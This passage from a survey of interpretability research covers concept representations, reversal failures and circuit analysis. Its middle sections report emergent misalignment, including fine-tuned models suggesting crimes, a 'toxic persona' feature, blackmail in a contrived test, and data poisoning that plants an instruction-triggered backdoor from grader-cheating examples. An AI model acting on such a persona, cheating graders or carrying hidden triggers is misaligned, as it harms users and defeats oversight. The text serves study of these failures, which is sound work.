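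The researchers then repeated the swaps with each part separately. In one test, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions, and the researchers derived the concept vectors from other prompts about the same middle concept. The last column gives the results when they also prevented the remainder from changing the concept's J-space part in later layers.

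| Test | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item: new item among the top five | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question: new answer ranked first | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first row is partly expected, because the lens by definition picks out directions that affect the model's output. The second row is better evidence, since the middle concept never appears in the output. In that test, the J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance but most of the effect on the answer.

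### One swap, many questions

The most direct test of reuse is to make the same edit under different questions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France and swapped the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" at every position, across a band of middle layers. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. The edit was the same for all four questions, so it did not contain a separate answer for each.

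The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, giving 12 ordered pairs to swap, and four questions. That made 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials across the four categories. The expected answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Countries worked best and number words worst.

Failures occurred mostly when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. The successes are good evidence that several operations can use the same representation. But nearly half the trials failed even at double strength, so the France example is more favourable than a typical case.

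The weights suggest how so many operations could access one vector. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads also copied lens vectors between positions with unusual accuracy. Removing the top 1% of these heads disturbed the later contents of the J-space more than removing random heads from the same layers.

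### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space and measured what the model could still do. At every position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active lens vectors, except any for words the intact model was about to say. Some of the J-space's contents remain after this, because the researchers estimate that about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, although Anthropic describes the procedure as deleting the J-space entirely.

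Even under the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding answers in a supplied text. Its performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read intermediate results from the text.

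Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but they say they cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space. Performance fell on open trivia questions as well as on the reasoning tasks, but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

An experiment with Spanish passages shows that a model can also use the same information in two forms. Researchers replaced the model's representation of Spanish with one of French. The model then named French as the language of the passage and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language and hardly affected the continuations. One representation of the language therefore serves several kinds of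 question, but the model must have another way to track the language it is writing in.

### Limits of the lens and an outside replication

The lens has a vector only for concepts that fit in a single vocabulary entry. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words that the reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues add that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts are related, and that some lists make no sense to a human reader. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The method finds little in the first third of the layers, either because nothing suitable is there or because the lens cannot detect it.

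The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain shares information. In this theory, many specialised processors work separately, and a shared channel with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see the same function in the J-space, which has limited capacity and passes information to many other parts of the model (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They suspect that the count of 25 active words overstates the capacity, since several words may describe one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any time.

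In the brain, information also tends to enter the workspace all at once or not at all. After an early draft of the commentary, Gurnee's team tested whether the same was true of the model by giving it a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation switched sharply to one country or the other.

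The brain's workspace and the J-space differ more in mechanism than in function. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. They also expect the brain to use dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that represent everything else.

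Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, repeated some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B with two colleagues. In the commentary, Nanda accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. The team reproduced the multilingual result, both by reading the lens and by swapping concepts. On two-step questions, though, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris have closely related vectors. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. For now, the evidence that the lens finds reusable middle concepts comes mostly from Claude.

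### A rule as a direction

A model can also reuse a rule. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and sees whether the answer earned money. From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who has understood that the answers reverse together can change the other three after one mistake, instead of relearning each answer separately.

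A model could easily switch rules if it represented the current rule and the current word in separate directions. If c is the direction for the rule, the model could change the rule by adding c to the activation, whatever the word is. Zeng and Wang measured this separation in two ways. The parallelism score is high when the difference between the two rules points in the same direction under different conditions. Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a classifier trained to distinguish the rules under some conditions still works under others.

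The researchers classified a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first new word after a mistake. People showed inference more often than models did, and among open-weight models, larger ones did so more often than smaller ones. In sessions that showed inference, accuracy on that word was over 90% for people and about 80% for models. Because the researchers selected these sessions for good performance on that word, the sudden recovery does not by itself show that people and models use the same method.

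In the sessions that showed inference, the models' middle and upper layers tended to represent the rule separately from the word. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned models on sequences from the game, parallelism rose by about 33% and cross-condition generalisation by about 13%. When they trained the upper layers directly towards this geometry, generalisable inference became 2.7 times as common. This suggests that the geometry helps cause the inference, although the training could also have changed other things in the model.

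### Facts that work only in the first step

A shared representation helps only if the next step can use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. They also trained it on two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own. They then tested it on new combinations, and repeated the experiment with a looped model, described below.

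| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step questions | Used in two-step questions | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in two-step questions | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-step questions | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model had learned every individual fact, but it could use an isolated fact only as the first step, not as the second. By layer 5, it had found the entity that links the two facts and represented it consistently. Late in training, the model usually still got the final answer right when the researchers replaced this representation with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. The representation was therefore reusable, and the failure came after the model had formed it.

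When the model is asked for an isolated fact, its lower layers look it up and its upper layers only have to turn the result into an output word. In a two-step question, the upper layers must look up a second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that were the second step of some training question. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained just the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal activations, without any further two-step questions. The model then did substantially better on the combinations it had previously failed.

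The looped model avoids the problem by using the same weights for its lower four layers and its upper four, so what it learns about looking up a fact in the first pass is available in the second. Looped models correctly answered 62% to 66% of two-step questions made from real Wikidata facts when both facts had appeared in training only on their own.

Ordinary language models show signs of the same difficulty. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions that models had answered wrongly. When they fed activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the models often produced the right answer. The models had found the middle entity, but apparently too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact.

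This limits what we can conclude from the France and Dallas examples. Training text mentions the capitals of countries and states in many different contexts, so the later layers have had many examples to learn from. An operation that works for every well-known country could still fail for a fact that appeared only once or twice in training.

### The reversal curse

Models sometimes fail to recall a fact even in a single step when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the mother only 33% of the time. They also fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". The models could not name the director when given the film.

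The reversed question must follow from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. For example, "A dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog, whereas "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" does imply that Tom Cruise is her son.

The failure makes sense given how MLP neurons work. If a neuron's input vector k matches "Tom Cruise's mother" and its output vector v promotes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", nothing in the neuron makes it respond to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" by promoting "Tom Cruise's mother". Training on the sentence in one order only needs to produce the connection in that direction.

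Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that the reversal problem persists with ordinary next-token training. In one of their four tests, they trained a small model on 40,000 possible statements, leaving out only the reversed versions of 200 facts. The model had seen every relation reversed many times, but its accuracy on the missing statements was close to zero. It is therefore unlikely that the model failed because it didn't understand what a reversed relation means. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to word order and reports that training on both orders largely removes it.

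Other training methods do much better on reversed questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues hid words in a sentence and trained a model to restore them from the words on both sides. They also gave an ordinary model the sentence with words hidden and trained it to predict the complete sentence that followed. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, the first method reached 86.4% accuracy and the second 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the first entity in a fact, so that the model never had to work it out from the second, accuracy fell to zero.

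Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact in one form that worked in both directions. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably use the difference in activations to tell a fact and its reverse from two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably learn a separate entry for each direction, though they have not ruled out a more complicated connection. The largest model they tested had four billion parameters. Much larger models can often avoid the problem for famous facts because their training text contains both versions.

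### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of duplication could be widespread. They compared two groups of small networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour. One group came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other group in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures.

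Both kinds of network drew nearly identical images but were organised very differently. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the skull recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because the same weights affect unrelated parts of the picture.

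They suggest that large models may have similar defects, which would make it harder to apply what they have learned in new situations. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Each network was trained to draw a single picture, so its training didn't favour concepts that would work in others, while a language model has to use the same countries, people and rules in a vast number of texts. The two-way facts are a closer example, because the model answers correctly in both directions but apparently has to learn each direction separately.

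## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

When several computations use the same representation, a change to it affects all of them. Swapping the representation of France for that of China did this on one prompt at a time. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights, and the effects can appear on subjects that aren't in the fine-tuning dataset.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, a forum post from the same year, mentions fantasies about world domination and the choice of Hitler as an ideal dinner guest. *Model Organisms for Emergent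 Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey, taken before the result was published, in which experts found it highly unexpected.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with more controls. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts from the original study, such as a request for quick ways to make money. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

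All the sets of wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The results from the correct sets show that narrow fine-tuning does not always damage a model's good behaviour. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, though the grader excluded satirical replies, which were more common from models trained on absurd answers.

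Safety training made little difference in these experiments. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer, so the model could not have learned malice from the wording of someone else's examples. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) links the effect to narrow unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove one specific behaviour.

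Newer models are still susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that their susceptibility scores span almost the entire scale it uses. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently better than older ones. All eight also became less coherent, and two lost more than five percentage points on capability tests, so some of the apparent change in character may be a loss of skill.

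### A character as a feature

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with pre-training. To predict novels, forums and transcripts, a model must learn to write as many kinds of people, some of them unpleasant. If it represents an unpleasant character as a feature, fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen that feature, because the feature makes bad advice more likely. The character's other behaviours then appear when the model writes about other subjects.

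To look for features of this kind, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Record the average activation of every feature on the test prompts in both models.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Add each one's direction to the original model's activations and see whether it becomes misaligned. Subtract the direction from the fine-tuned models and see whether they recover.
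4. Read the texts that activate the features that pass both tests.

The strongest of the ten features they selected, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Changes in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the sample. Several of the other selected features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The o3-mini models sometimes referred to a character, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning.

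The intervention in step 3 is good evidence that these features can cause and suppress the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they are the whole cause, because the team chose them for having this effect. Different datasets also activated different mixtures of the ten features and led to different kinds of misconduct. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any one model's pattern of misconduct.

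OpenAI's follow-up paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, looked at the features that fine-tuning had weakened. The feature that decreased most normally responds strongly at the start of the assistant's reply, and to explanatory writing in general. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Many of the features that restore good behaviour cause little misalignment when subtracted from the original model, whereas the toxic and sarcastic features cause misalignment when added and reduce it when subtracted. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a different character and weaken the model's usual one.

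Individual neurons give a similar picture. Fine-tuning could strengthen an existing character just by making the right neurons fire in more situations, without changing what they write to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Their cases included models with emergent misalignment and models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pre-training, and that the changed neurons can help an auditor discover a behaviour the model's trainers have hidden. (Whether neurons are the best units for analysing a model is a separate dispute.)

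These cases are relatively easy to trace. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and that the main effect of short, narrow fine-tuning should be among the most noticeable changes in the model. The effects of the long, varied training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be much harder to trace.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

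A model could fit a set of bad medical advice perfectly by giving bad answers to medical questions and behaving normally otherwise. This narrow solution combines a tendency to give bad advice with a check on the topic. The check never lowers the loss, because every question in the dataset is medical, but it still requires some change to the weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The broad solution is to give bad advice on any topic, which doesn't require the check. In the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, training similarly favours the more efficient solution, although there it is the one people wanted.

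Turner and colleagues showed how small the change can be. They used a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small addition to it. In the smallest version, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b:

W′x = Wx + (a · x)b

The adapter measures how much of one direction, a, is present in the input x and adds a proportional amount of another direction, b, to the output. One such adapter on a single matrix was enough to produce emergent misalignment. Using cleaner datasets than the original, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a model with 14 billion, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, while 99% of answers remained coherent.

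The adapter is too small to encode new opinions on crime, politics and dinner guests, so it must be using something already in the model. But a small adapter need not have a broad effect. If a were a direction present only in medical questions, the same adapter would change only the answers to those questions. Training evidently leads to a different a.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined this preference in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) and argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misconduct confined to the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a good narrow solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), varying the learning schedule to push one fine-tuning run towards different solutions. None of the strong runs combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects. This result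 does not prove that narrow solutions are rare, but it suggests that ordinary adjustments to training are unlikely to reach one.

### Facts, periods and favourite animals

If fine-tuning tends to strengthen whichever existing concept best accounts for the data, it should do this with concepts other than bad characters too. Treutlein and colleagues found a harmless example in 2024, when they fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards, a model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. Treating the number as another name for Paris accounts for all the distances and lets the model use everything else it knows about the city, whereas memorising the distances would need a separate change for each one. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden fact was complicated.

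In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century names for birds also behaved as though it were living in that century when asked about other subjects. For instance, it cited the telegraph as an important recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless personal details, such as a liking for Wagner, that together matched Hitler's biography, and the model took on his character more generally. In these cases too, a narrow rule would have fitted the data, but a concept the model already had also fitted it and required less learning.

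Subliminal learning looks similar but probably has a different cause. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists became fonder of owls too. The lists do not describe owls, so no concept in the data explains the change. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes in its definition of subliminal learning that both models start from the same weights.

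A proof by Cloud and colleagues shows why this condition matters. In simplified form:

1. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let G be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Gd.
2. The student begins at the same starting weights and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output. With squared error as the loss, this step is a positive multiple of GᵀGd.
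3. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the step with d. It is a positive multiple of dᵀGᵀGd = ‖Gd‖², which is a square and cannot be negative.

So the student either moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance away, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, its slopes would differ from the teacher's, the square would disappear, and nothing would guarantee the direction. The proof covers one small step in which the student sees the teacher's exact outputs. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the result explains why the trait can spread but not how strongly it will.

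At Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda investigated three traits that appeared in a version of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Two, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the example answers. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed these traits, but deleting those prompts did not. The new answers evidently counteracted the traits, while the rest of the data was enough to produce them. The researchers still do not know which examples, or what property of them, passed on the traits.

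### Predicting where the effect spreads

The persona explanation was proposed after the result it explains, which had surprised nearly everyone. Predicting the effects of fine-tuning with it requires knowing which concept a dataset will strengthen, and often several would fit. Insecure code might come from a malicious hacker, a careless beginner or a lesson on common mistakes. Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona by measuring which features had become more active after training.

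The researchers found that the toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. When they mixed correct and incorrect data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. The feature had already risen substantially at 5% incorrect data, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Someone monitoring the feature could have suspected a problem earlier, but only after training a model and only if they knew which feature to watch.

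Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival account that does make predictions before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its middle-layer activations to get a central point m. For a new prompt with activation h, they then computed

distance = 1 − (h · m) / (‖h‖‖m‖)

which is 0 when h and m point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. They predicted that prompts closer to the training data would produce worse answers after fine-tuning. On 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, the average rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (A value of −1 would mean that the more distant prompts always got the less evil answers.) In the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

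This is a real forecast, although the method favoured a strong correlation. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which hides differences between individual prompts, and reported the layer with the best correlation. For every dataset except the insecure-code data, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The distance also predicts where a dataset's effects will appear if it has any, but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment, since correct medical advice would presumably be just as close to a medical question as bad advice.

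In the same study, rewriting bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same. If fine-tuning simply taught a model that it was a bad character, one would expect format to matter less.

They also tested an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different datasets develop nearly the same direction for misalignment. In Olmo 3.1, an open-weight model, the directions from medical and financial advice were indeed similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). The researchers then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice:

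| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

So no single direction controls misalignment in every case. The last row is odd even on Li and colleagues' account, because removing a nearly perpendicular direction should have had little effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that even where the directions agree, different attention heads and neurons could be producing the behaviour.

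Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. When they told models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, distance from the insecure-code data no longer predicted the answers, with an average correlation of −0.08 over four models. Olmo did not fit this pattern, since its correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning. The findings count against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a partial one, because a persona need not be equally active on every prompt. The toxic feature might respond most strongly to prompts like those in training. Distance would then predict where the character appears, while the feature would explain what it does there.

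Neither account explains the effects of small wording changes well. Adding random tokens to the end of a question hardly alters its meaning, but it often changed how evil the answers were, and distance did not predict these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in three models, but finding that direction requires a model that is already misaligned.

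*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports the most negative results. It reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Quick recovery, for example, depended largely on the length of the responses. Before lengths were matched, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, much as Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated it in 35 training steps. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the change. This conflicts with the clean separation Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and may mean that their result depends on the model, the datasets or the method of finding features.

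Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. This data alone had almost no effect on the model's answers to other questions. When they added honest examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 16% when the prompt included that instruction. The rate didn't change under an ordinary instruction.

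They explain this with a regression model, in which the learner has to decide how much of a trait to attribute to the task and how much to the trigger, here the instruction. Suppose the task has strength 3 as an input, the trigger has strength 1, and the trait has to come out as 1:

3w₁ + w₂ = 1

The solution with the smallest weights is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. With these weights, the trigger alone produces only 0.1 of the trait on an unrelated question. The honest examples add a second requirement, 3w₁ = 0, because they contain the task without the trait. Now w₁ must be 0 and w₂ must be 1, so the trigger produces the full trait on any question.

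Here the model learns to check for the instruction because the added data makes that check useful in training, which the narrow dataset alone does not. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with the old bird names and with subliminal learning, though only in small models and on datasets built for the purpose. The same examples can therefore be nearly harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another, and a developer who inspects each source of data separately could miss it.

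## What counts as reverse-engineering a model

Researchers have offered competing explanations of emergent misalignment, and of how language models add, with experiments to support each one. To choose between them, people need some agreement on what an explanation has to do. Researchers who say they have reverse-engineered part of a model may have achieved any of four things:

- They found that some information is present. A probe could read nesting depth from the activations of the small bracket models, for instance.
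- They showed that a component matters. Cutting one attention link in those models ruined their accuracy on widely separated brackets.
- They described an algorithm, such as adding two numbers by adding their angles on a circle.
- They gave a complete account, from which someone could build a replacement that behaves like the original on every input.

A model can contain information that has little effect on its output. Researchers can also find that a component affects the output without knowing what the component does. A complete replacement is the hardest to achieve, and it counts as an explanation only if a person can follow it.

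### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference in score was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

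They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads also supply this position, although induction heads are better known for copying.
2. At the last word of the prompt, another group of heads collects this information from the second "John". They use it to change the queries of the heads in step 3, so that those heads attend less to "John".
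3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its score.

The algorithm is therefore to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage, they took what one head passes directly to later components, replaced it with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured the effect. They also checked that name movers copy names in general. When they passed a name through one of these heads, the same name was among the top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

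Other heads complicated the account, including some that lower the score of whatever name they attend to. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

The backups led Wang and colleagues to propose three criteria for a circuit. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is any set of components removed from both, and F is the average score difference between the two names. To calculate F for the circuit alone, they replaced every other head's output with its average on prompts with three unrelated names.

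| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance |
| Completeness | F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), for every K | Close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 apart for sets chosen to make the gap large |
| Minimality | For every component, there is some K such that removing the component as well changes F noticeably | Every component changes F by at least 1% of the model's score difference |

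A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower scores, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But when the researchers removed the same heads from both the small circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its performance. The 26-head circuit did better on this test, but it still differed from the model by 3.09, so it is also incomplete. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and Wang and colleagues did not establish what they contribute. They identified important heads and an algorithm that describes them, but did not fully explain how the model does the task.

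The algorithm did help Wang and colleagues find prompts that confuse the model. If the model looks for the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

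### Matching an algorithm to a network

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand an information-processing system. In this case, the goal is to predict who receives the drink. The algorithm is to drop the repeated name and output the other. The implementation is the set of heads and weights that run the algorithm. Descriptions at different levels can all be correct, but two algorithms for the same goal can be competing explanations of the same model. For example, a model could instead work out whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then output the second name in the case of A, B, A and the first in the case of A, B, B.

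*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general way to test whether a network uses a given algorithm. The aim is a description that is simpler than the weights and activations but still true to them. The method treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables that determine one another's values. An explanation consists of the algorithm, which is the smaller model, and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. It is faithful if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

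Suppose a network receives four objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes L, whether the first two objects are the same, and R, whether the last two are the same, then answers "yes" if L and R agree. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the objects A, A, B, C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on D, E, F, F. L is false and R is true, so the answer is again "no".
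3. Repeat the first run, but give L its value from the second. L and R are now both false, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the network, by copying the activations that supposedly represent L from the second run into the first. The network should now answer "yes" too.

This is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result of each patch. Both original runs give "no", so a patch that merely carried over an answer would fail the test. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues show that many other techniques, including ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering, fit this framework.

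### A chip whose design was known

A researcher who studies a language model usually has no independent description to check an explanation against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose a system that does have such a description. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

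Engineers understand this chip thoroughly. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. These include registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which contains adders. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this hierarchy the methods would recover.

| Method | Finding | What the design shows |
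|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps with basic operations such as addition |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The ones examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
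| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | Influence runs in both directions |
| Summarise all activity as six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Correct, but this explains little about how the chip processes information |

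The methods found real structure but did not recover the cycle of reading, decoding and executing instructions. More data would not have helped, because the researchers already had all of it.

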